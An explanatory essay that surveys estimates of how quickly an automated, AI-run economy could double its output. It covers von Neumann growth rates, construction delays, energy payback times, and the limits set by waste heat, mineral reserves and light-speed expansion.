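Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses this as an example of the best current practice in his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Most factories take one to two years. Chip plants take longer. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 xAI took 122 days, by its own account, to turn a former appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. It already had a building, and it brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power.

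Waiting for electrical equipment often delays a project more than construction does. In 2025, buyers of large gas turbines and transformers commonly waited two years or more. Most of that wait is time in a queue, since making one transformer takes far less time. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* excludes these backlogs from its estimates and counts only the time needed to make and install the equipment. Some of that time is physical, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and engineers have to tune a new chip plant before most of its chips work.

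Queues would still matter at the start of a boom, because a manufacturer with a full order book can't meet a sudden rise in demand until it expands. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested computer memory as an example. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, when demand from data centres exceeded what manufacturers could make.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. A company that has trained a good AI system can run millions of copies immediately, but a company that has designed a perfect robot needs years to make millions of them. They divide the process into three stages:

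1. AI directs human workers.
2. Robots and other machines replace the human workers and build more of themselves.
3. Machines on an atomic scale build almost any structure that physics allows.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make the average worker about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better planning would multiply output by about three, the gap between top firms and average ones. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double output again. The product is 12, which they round to ten. The gain from moving office workers is doubtful, since twice as many people can't get twice as much out of machines that are already busy. The total gain also happens only once, because people can't become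 more efficient indefinitely.

Growth in the second stage can continue because each new robot adds to the workforce that makes robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work. They imagine humanoid robots that copy themselves without human help and must build their own factories from scratch. They also report that US manufacturing produces $2.6 billion of value a year with $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures should be in trillions, according to official statistics, but the error doesn't affect their ratio. That ratio implies that US manufacturing takes about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth.

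In their main text, they estimate that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but in their appendix they conclude that a few years is more likely. They note that people would help at first and that robot makers could take over existing factories. With human workers, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all at times doubled about every two years. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

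### Learning by building

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. If robots took half as much work to make, a robot population could double in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times other industries had to double their production before their costs halved. It took 1 to 10 doublings in chemicals, 2 to 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They expect it to take 1 to 5 for robots.

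They apply this to the growth from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots today to 100 trillion, which is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots if each used as much energy as a human body. The table shows how long these doublings would take if the first took a year. The last column assumes that no doubling can take less than two weeks.

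| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Doubling time at the end | Time for 30 doublings | Time with a two-week minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 9.8 years | 9.9 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years | 2.9 years |

Nobody could assemble a robot in 0.03 seconds, so at least the last row extends the learning curve far beyond where it could hold. But the total time depends mostly on the early doublings, made with technology close to today's, and little on the final speed. In the middle row, a two-week minimum adds less than five months, because the first few doublings take up most of the six years. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, the process would take 12 years without the minimum.

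Davidson and Hadshar warn that robots also need factories, machine tools and infrastructure. If one of these became cheaper more slowly than robots did, and nothing could replace it, it would hold back all the rest.

### Von Neumann's maximum growth rate

Binder's series covers this wider set of equipment using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explains that an entry for aluminium smelting might show the electricity, ore and machining smelters use. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such data to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy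 can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

Suppose an economy consists only of metal and machines. In a year, a machine can either make 6 tonnes of metal or assemble 3 new machines, each containing 4 tonnes of metal. If two thirds of the machines make metal, they produce 4 tonnes a year for every machine in the economy, which is enough for one new machine. The remaining third can assemble exactly that many, so the economy adds machines at a rate of one a year for each machine it has.

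No other division of the work gives faster growth. If more machines made metal, too few would be left to assemble it, and if fewer did, the assemblers would run out of metal. With only a sixth of the machines making metal, the growth rate would fall to 0.25 a year, and most of the assemblers would be idle. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, the best possible rate would be 0.9 a year.

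A growth rate of 1 a year means a doubling time of about eight months rather than a year, because new machines start making more machines before the year is over. In general, the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = (A + D + gB)x

Here x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of each industry's output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the replacements for equipment that wears out, and B the equipment the industry needs to have. In the equation, the economy produces just enough of everything to supply its industries, replace worn-out equipment and expand all its equipment at the rate g. Only one growth rate, von Neumann's maximum, satisfies the equation with positive output in every industry.

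### Results for the US economy

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied the method to official US data for 2017, which divide the economy into about 400 industries. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work but that every industry keeps its present production methods. He also assumed that a robot costs $30,000. If it works almost continuously and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. For computers, he assumed that matching the brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, so one server with eight AI chips could replace more than 100 workers.

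The table shows how the estimate falls as Binder adds costs and delays. The estimate assumes "emergency utilisation", in which plants run day and night, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance and similar needs.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Higher costs of mining and of replacing fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
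| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Replacing human workers makes little difference to the result because robots and data centres would be only about 2% of such an economy's output. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times the computing power, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. An economy that grew as fast as possible would consist mainly of heavy industry. Machinery, now about 1% of US output, would make up 17%, and construction almost 20%.

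Similar calculations for other rich countries, which use less detailed tables and treat labour as free, give comparable rates of 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. These countries have similar technology, so the agreement is better evidence for the method than for the assumption that robots can do all the work.

An economy without workers could grow faster by changing its production methods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and everything else that factories have only because they employ people. With construction delays also cut to the shortest yet demonstrated, the growth rate becomes 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine months. Some older methods could also speed growth because they used less machinery, which is the scarce input once labour is cheap. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people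 than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne. For this reason, Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. By combining the best methods from several decades with better management and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, he gets a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The top of that range is less certain than the bottom because it depends on how cheaply engineers could make a machine that needs to last only a few years, and on how well price data from 1947 describe goods that have changed since. The 0.88 figure depends only on machines that exist now, plus robots that can operate them.

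### Getting there from today's economy

The fastest-growing economy contains far more machine tools and steelworks than the present one. Binder first estimates the transition with a simple model, in which investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into a new automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The new sector is as productive as the old economy after

time = (1/g) × ln(1 + gK/s)

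Here s is the share of output invested and K is the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now spends on physical investment, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The doubling time changes much less than the investment share because the new sector soon produces most of its own equipment.

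A more detailed model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Steel and machinery output could double within months, since both industries are small compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities double last because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. At emergency utilisation and without construction delays, they take 2.4 years to double. If new equipment takes half a year to become productive and the economy reinvests half its output, they take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 more to double again.

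The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would save at most a few months, because people still use most of these buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

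These times start when AI and robots can do all the work, so any gradual automation before then would shorten them. But the model also assumes a single planner who knows the best allocation from the first day. Real investors would have to discover it, and some would build the wrong factories, which would lengthen the times.

### Why delays limit fast growth most

A two-year construction project costs little in an economy that grows by 3% a year. In one that doubles every year, all the steel and concrete in the project could have helped to quadruple production in the meantime. If each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work after a delay of L years, the growth rate is

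g = a × e^(−gL)

The last factor is how much smaller the economy was when the builders committed the materials. The table compares growth with no delay and with a six-month delay.

| New capital per unit of capital per year | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 1.5 months |

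The delay adds about 40% to the doubling time in the first row and makes it about 17 times longer in the last. Once machines are very productive, further productivity gains barely shorten the doubling time unless the machines can also be built faster.

The delay that affects growth is shorter than the construction time, because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. Binder estimates it at about half the construction time. He thinks robots working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, which gives a delay of two to three months. In his model, a half-year delay for buildings alone cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.49. He assumes regulation causes no delay, so any time spent on permits would be additional.

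### Energy payback time

Von Neumann's rate depends on every industry, but a single industry can also set a limit. Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days.

If a power system grows at a rate g and has an energy payback time T, it must use a share g × T of its output to build more of itself. That share can't exceed 1, so the growth rate can't exceed 1/T. A payback time of one year, which is typical of today's large solar installations, therefore limits growth to a continuously compounded 100% a year, or a doubling about every eight months, even if all the electricity goes into building more panels.

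Energy is the tightest limit of this kind in the US data. Binder calculated payback times, meaning how long each industry takes to produce as much as its own expansion requires, assuming that plants run at emergency utilisation and the equipment for human workers is removed. The payback time is about 29 days for machine tool makers, 18 for iron and steel plants, 30 for power stations with the present mix of fuels, and 40 for oil and gas producers. If solar panels replaced the fuels, the payback time for electricity would be almost 1.6 years.

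If the whole economy switched to solar panels, it could grow at no more than 0.48 a year, doubling every 1.4 years. With today's fuels, the maximum is 1.15 a year, or a doubling every 0.6 years. Neither figure accounts for construction delays. Free energy would raise the maximum only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Solar power would slow growth this much only if manufacturers kept making panels roughly as they do now.

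### A solar power system designed to copy itself

Today's solar panels contain a lot of glass and metal because their owners want them to last 25 years or more. An economy that doubled every few weeks would have little use for panels that last that long, since most of its equipment at any time would be only weeks old. With help from Claude, Binder therefore worked out what a solar power system would look like if its parts needed to last only one year and were designed to take as little energy as possible to make.

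His panel is a plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground. It has two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light very well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass one. The system stores power for the night in batteries that work by rusting iron and reversing the process, and aluminium cables carry power up to 1,000 kilometres. With today's methods of making the materials, the complete system would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

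That figure leaves out the energy it takes to build the factories. A smelter that runs for decades spreads this cost over a huge amount of metal, but in a growing economy the average machine has been running for a time of only 1/g. Binder estimated how long each plant has to run before as much energy has passed through its process as it took to build the plant. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days, and a plant that makes silicon power switches takes 151. Combining all the processes gives

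10.4g + 154g² = 1

with g measured per day. The first term is the energy that goes into the power system, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, or 20 a year.

| What the limit includes | Growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the power system only | 35 | 7 days |
| Processing delays as well | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy in the factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
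| Energy in the factories and all processing and building delays | 16 | 16 days |

Most processing steps take hours. The slowest, refining copper and nickel with an electric current, takes about a week, but these metals account for little of the energy. A solar panel also can't deliver power until sunrise. Moving materials between factories could take longer than all of these delays. Binder considered four designs, with and without storage and long cables, and allowed up to 12 days for every link in the supply chain. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

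Nobody has built any part of this system on the scale it would need. Manufacturers don't yet mass-produce the two-layer perovskite cells, and researchers have tested the proposed battery catalyst for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to work for a year. The estimate also assumes that delivery vehicles make up for the energy used to build them in a nineteenth of the running time that the trucking industry's equipment needs now. But the main gain comes from using much less material, so it doesn't depend on any one invention. A payback time ten times as long as Binder estimates, 104 days, would still be much shorter than today's.

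This limit applies only to energy supply. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could well be slower. The design shows that energy doesn't have to limit growth to a doubling every year or so, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could double in weeks.

### Living things and the laws of thermodynamics

Living things show that some complicated systems can copy themselves quickly. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in about ten minutes, and the fastest algae, which live on sunlight, take a few hours. Bacteria also have a limit that resembles von Neumann's. A ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, contains about 7,500 amino acids and can join about 20 a second. It needs about six minutes to make the proteins for another ribosome, so a cell that relies on such ribosomes can't double faster than that.

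An economy has to produce much more than bacteria do, so Davidson and Hadshar look at the fastest-reproducing animals with brains, which can at least respond to their surroundings in complicated ways. Fruit fly populations can double in days in good conditions. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and their populations can double in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from such comparisons that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks too. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, uses a similar comparison to suggest that a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

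The comparison shows that complex bodies can be copied quickly, but animals start with an advantage. A rat eats food that other living things have already made from air, water and minerals, whereas an industrial economy has to turn rock into metal. Algae do start from simple ingredients, but they can't replace the metal in power lines and bridges.

Smaller machines might copy themselves faster. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. The shop could later make full-sized goods. The reader acknowledged that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Binder's limits would still apply to very small machines that had to store power overnight and send it over long distances. Binder thinks energy supply might double in several days if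 the machines did everything locally.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material, such as iron from ore, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every process in Binder's solar power system reached its minimum, the payback time excluding factories would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Engineers can therefore gain only a factor of about three this way, much less than by making panels thinner.

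The physicist Jeremy England proposed a more general limit in 2013. He argued that each act of self-replication has to produce at least a certain amount of entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system and its surroundings can have:

entropy produced ≥ k × ln(growth rate / decay rate)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and the decay rate is how often a copy spontaneously turns back into its ingredients. All else being equal, a durable replicator that grows fast must therefore give off more heat than a fragile one that grows slowly. But the minimum heat rises only with the logarithm of the growth rate, so growing ten times faster adds only about 10^−20 joules per copy at room temperature, which is negligible for a robot.

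The physicist Artemy Kolchinsky argued in 2024 that the formula doesn't connect growth and decay in this way. If one molecule and some ingredients become two molecules, the exact reverse requires two molecules to meet, so it can't happen at a fixed rate for each molecule. Real replicators usually decay by a different process, into waste products instead of their original ingredients, and the heat from copying then puts no limit on how fast they decay. England's formula gives no general speed limit if Kolchinsky is right, and even if he is wrong, the limit is too weak to slow a factory. The energy in materials and the time that processing takes are much tighter constraints.

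### Chips, missing workers and the meaning of a maximum

The strongest doubts about Binder's yearly doubling concern computer chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought it would be hard to double advanced chip production every year with present technology. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip plants are only a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that investors can offset long construction times by building more plants. The reader answered that this depends on whether any amount of money can rapidly expand such a complicated industry, and that a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings.

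The cost of chips doesn't resolve this disagreement. Input-output tables record how much one industry spends on another's products, so a cheap part that nobody can replace looks unimportant in them. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Chip plants also take a long time to build, so investors have to plan far ahead. If a plant takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, plants started now have to serve eight times today's demand. Another reader suggested that robots could use older kinds of chip, which more companies know how to make. That would make production easier, but the AI would have to run well on those chips.

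Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That works if people can learn the remaining jobs and live near them. A twentyfold increase is more than four doublings, so at one doubling a year the shortage would begin after about four years.

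A reader also asked who would buy so many goods, since people can consume only so much. Others answered that factories can buy from one another and that countries in an arms race might want almost unlimited production. Binder's equation does not depend on consumer demand, because it describes how fast production could grow if factory owners wanted it to. He estimates that output would double about every 20 months if owners reinvested half of it and people consumed the rest.

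A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder thinks competition between countries would make it hard to hold back from such growth. His growth rates all assume AI and robots that can already do the physical work. He writes that current AI systems are not close to that, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

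## How much growth energy, heat, minerals and distance allow

An economy that doubled its energy supply every year, or every few weeks, would soon approach limits that now seem remote. It would reach even a limit of a billion times present use after about thirty doublings.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply at most about 3,000 times present energy use, and that the Sun's total output is a billion times that. The table shows how long growth would take to reach each limit.

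| Growth in energy supply | Doublings | At 20 years each | At 1 year each | At 2 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From present use to the limit of solar power on Earth | 11.5 | 230 years | 11.5 years | 5 months |
| From there to the Sun's whole output | 30 | 600 years | 30 years | 14 months |
| Total | 41.5 | 830 years | 41.5 years | 19 months |

A 20-year doubling time means growth of 3.5% a year, a little faster than energy use has grown in recent decades. A one-year doubling time is close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy that uses existing production methods, and a two-week doubling time is close to the shortest he calculated for energy supply alone.

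When growth is fast, an error in estimating a ceiling hardly changes the date at which growth reaches it. If the true ceiling is a tenth of the estimate, growth reaches it 3.3 doublings sooner. That is 66 years sooner at the slowest pace in the table, but less than seven weeks at the fastest.

### Two estimates of solar power on Earth

Binder's own figure for solar power is much lower than 3,000 times present use. He calculates that panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses 18 to 20 terawatts, so this is about 330 times present use, or 8.4 doublings.

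His figure counts electricity from panels that engineers could plausibly mass-produce. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. His panels convert a quarter of that into electricity and lose a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts per square metre. Multiplying by the world's 149 million square kilometres of land gives 6 petawatts. Even this is generous, because it assumes that all land, including Antarctica, is as sunny as that site and that none is needed for farms, forests or cities.

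The 3,000-fold figure only makes sense for the whole planet, oceans included. Even over that area, it comes to more than 100 watts per square metre, while sunlight at the surface averages about 185. Panels would have to convert more than half of that sunlight, which no existing solar cell does. Binder's panels would supply about 1,000 times present energy use if they covered all the land and oceans.

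The two estimates are only about three doublings apart. To anyone who wanted to keep living on the land, that difference would matter less than how much land the panels left free.

### Why using energy warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A computer chip turns its electricity into heat at once, and a car's motion becomes heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so when people release extra heat, the surface warms until radiation carries that heat away too. Carbon dioxide warms the planet differently, by making it harder for heat to escape, so a fusion reactor that emitted no carbon dioxide would still add heat.

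Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple equation for the size of the effect:

warming = T × [(1 + H/S)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the present surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), H is the waste heat per square metre, and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The formula has a fourth root because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. Energy use would have to grow about 70-fold, or six doublings, for its waste heat to match the effect of those gases.

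Solar power adds less heat than fusion or fossil fuel because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the surface would otherwise have reflected. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives, so perfectly black panels that turned all the light they absorbed into useful power would add about 30% as much heat as fusion or fossil fuel would for the same amount of energy.

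| Energy use compared with today | Warming from fusion, fission or fossil fuel | Warming from ideal solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1 °C | 0.04 °C |
| 100 times | 1.2 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 330 times | 3.9 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 1,000 times | 11 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 3,000 times | 31 °C | 10 °C |

The figures in the solar column could be too high or too low. Panels with 25% efficiency need four times the area of ideal ones to produce the same power, so they could darken four times as much ground. But clouds do most of the Earth's reflecting, and the sea is already about as dark as a solar panel. Panels on bright desert sand would warm the planet much more than panels at sea.

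Both columns probably understate the warming, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because their equation leaves out changes in the atmosphere. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. With mainstream estimates of such feedbacks included, the warming would be two or three times as large. Heat from fusion or fossil fuel would then add a degree at 30 to 40 times present energy use, after about five doublings.

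Waste heat would also cause problems in some places long before it affected the global average temperature. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that heat from cities will warm whole continental regions by 0.4 to 0.9 °C by 2100.

### Murphy's calculation and the replies to it

In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 commentary, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated what would happen if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. In just over 400 years, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and people would be using about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Murphy uses this calculation to show that growth has to stop. He doesn't expect it to get that far, and thinks energy use may well peak within decades as fossil fuels run out.

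Heat from growing energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable before the planet boiled. Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels of warming. At 6 °C, an ecological modelling study suggests, global biodiversity could collapse. At 42 °C, an Earth-like planet could start to lose its water to space. In their equation, heat from fusion or fossil fuel causes 6 °C of warming at about 500 times present energy use and 42 °C at about 4,300 times. They find that energy growth of around 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

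*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) checks Murphy's figure using climate models. It estimates when waste heat would start a runaway greenhouse, in which a warming planet traps heat faster than it can radiate it away. This takes heating equivalent to 10% to 21% more sunlight, or more, depending on how a model treats clouds. Waste heat would reach the 10% to 21% range at roughly 600 to 1,250 times present energy use, which would take about 300 years at 2.3% annual growth.

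They agree with Murphy's physics but doubt that energy use will keep growing so fast. Since 1965 the world has produced about 1.2% more output per unit of energy each year. If that trend and the growth in income per person continued while population stayed constant, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and the limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away.

A constant human population would do much less to hold down energy use if robots and computers did the work, because their numbers could keep growing. Better efficiency could help more, at least in computing, where chips might eventually do about a million times as much work per joule as they did in 2025. Other uses of energy have less room to improve. LED lamps, Murphy notes, are already within a factor of three of their theoretical maximum efficiency.

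Murphy also argues that output can't grow forever on a fixed energy supply. Suppose physical goods made up half the economy and only the other half could grow. If the economy as a whole grew 2.3% a year, physical goods would fall to 5% of it after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free, and one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. This suggests that physical goods' share of the economy has a minimum, but not how low it is. Farming is already a tiny share of US output, yet nobody has bought up the food supply.

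Blocking sunlight would gain little time. Even if the Earth absorbed no sunlight, waste heat would supply as much heat as sunlight does now once energy use reached about 6,000 times its present level. That is only three or four doublings beyond the level at which waste heat causes 6 °C of warming. In the economic model of *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025), growth lasts only if people deal with waste heat. The most effective measure would be to move energy-intensive industry into space, where its heat could escape without warming the Earth.

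The oceans would delay the warming, which would make very fast growth harder to control. Energy use at 500 times the present level would release 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, enough to warm the top 70 metres of the sea by about 3 °C in the first year. If energy use doubled every two weeks, it could pass a dangerous level by several doublings before most of the resulting warming occurred.

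### Which minerals run short first

Binder also compared the materials in his lightweight solar power system with the world's known reserves, meaning deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Element | Needed for 1 petawatt (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out | Compared with present use |
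|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 61 terawatts | 3.4 times |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 69 terawatts | 3.9 times |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts | 27 times |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 terawatts | 30 times |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts | 62 times |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts | 180 times |

Caesium and iodine, which the panels need for their light-absorbing layers, would run short after only two doublings, and tin and nickel after about five. Binder writes that copper becomes a constraint only once panels cover most of the land, but his own figures suggest it would become one earlier. Even 1,500 million tonnes of copper, a wider estimate that includes deposits not yet worth mining, would be enough for panels on only about 28% of the land.

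These shortages are less serious than they look, because reserves depend on prices and technology. The world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mining companies have since dug up more than that, and reserves are now 980 million tonnes. The elements in a panel also remain after it wears out. Binder's panels last only a year, and recycling them could supply much of the material for their replacements. The shortages therefore mainly limit how large the power system can be at any one time.

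Engineers could also find other sources or materials. Seawater contains far more iodine than the system would need, although extracting one tonne would mean processing about 17 million tonnes of water. Binder expects that panels could work without caesium. Ordinary silicon panels need neither caesium nor iodine, and silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables.

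Abbot and Malani argue from historical data that people can switch away from resources that become scarce. Murphy argues against this kind of optimism, saying that past success is a poor guide because people use the easiest deposits first. Miners already have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper.

Switching to a more abundant material can also slow growth, even when it removes the limit set by the scarce one. Today's silicon panels take much longer than Binder's to generate the energy used to make them. If a lack of iodine forced builders to go back to silicon, energy supply could keep growing, but it would double in months instead of weeks.

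### How long it would take to surround the Sun with collectors

Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light hits the Earth. To use much more of it, people or machines would have to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors in orbit around the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960.

Epoch AI points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people rarely work out how hard such projects would be. One exception is *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe machines taking the planet Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors. The collectors power the mining and launch of more of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg roughly estimated that this would take 31 years, with most of the material leaving Mercury in the last few.

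Mercury contains enough material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. If its whole mass were spread over a sphere at its own distance from the Sun, each square metre would weigh about 8 kilograms, and a collector could be much lighter than that.

Energy wouldn't limit the pace much either. Sunlight is almost seven times as strong at Mercury as at Earth. If a collector weighed one kilogram per square metre and a thirtieth of the sunlight hitting it went into launching material, it would take about eight hours to supply the energy needed to lift its own mass off Mercury.

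The 31 years come mainly from Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that turning mined rock into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years. If a collector takes eight hours to return the energy used to produce it, the growth formula for delayed production gives a doubling about every six months with a five-year delay, and about every four weeks with a six-month delay. The five years are a guess about engineering, and nobody has yet mined anything on another planet or built a factory there. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows that this delay affects the result most.

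### Cubic growth at the speed of light

The Sun's output limits how much sunlight anyone can collect, but the solar system has other sources of energy. Fusing all the hydrogen in Jupiter would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in almost 100 million years. If energy use had already matched the Sun's output and kept doubling every year, it would use up that hydrogen in about 26 years. Longer growth would need the resources of other stars.

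Nothing can travel faster than light, so an expansion that starts today can't reach further than t light years in t years. The volume within reach is

V = (4/3)πt³

measured in cubic light years. It grows by 4πt² a year, and dividing that by V gives a growth rate of 3/t. If stars are spread evenly, the resources within reach grow at the same rate.

| Years since expansion began | Growth in reachable volume | Time for the next doubling |
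|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 3% a year | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% a year | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% a year | 2,600 years |

The reachable volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually grows more slowly than anything growing exponentially at a constant rate. A civilisation that hadn't yet used everything within reach could grow faster than the volume, but only until it had. Slower ships don't change the rate. At half the speed of light, the volume is always an eighth of what it would be at full light speed, but it still grows at 3/t.

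The same limit can be written as a distance. To keep growing at a rate g, a civilisation that already uses everything within a radius R has to expand its frontier at a speed of gR/3. At 3% growth a year, the required speed reaches the speed of light when the frontier is 100 light years away. At one doubling a year, this happens at 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star. The resources of other stars therefore can't sustain yearly doubling.

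Growth would slow even sooner because the Milky Way is a disc roughly 1,000 light years thick. Once an expansion had filled that thickness, it could spread only sideways, and its growth rate would fall to about 2/t. Murphy notes that at 2.3% a year, energy use would grow from the Sun's output to that of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy in 1,100 years, while light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

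This argument applies to energy and matter. It doesn't show that knowledge must stop growing or that people couldn't find better uses for the resources they had.

### Nachtrieb and Smith's timetable

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put several of these limits into one timetable. They write the time to each limit as

t = k/r

where r is the yearly growth rate of energy use and k is the natural logarithm of how far use has to grow. For the Sun's whole output k is about 31, and for all the sunlight that reaches the Earth it is about 9. They compare slow growth with the 15% a year at which, by their figures, AI's electricity use has grown over the past five years. The last column below applies their formulas to one doubling a year.

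| Limit | At 3% a year | At 15% a year | At one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 303 years | 61 years | 13 years |
| Waste heat boils water at the Earth's surface | 333 years | 67 years | 14 years |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 680 years | 147 years | 34 years |
| Using the Sun's whole output | 1,020 years | 204 years | 44 years |
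| Expansion has to reach the speed of light | 1,343 years | 237 years | 45 years |

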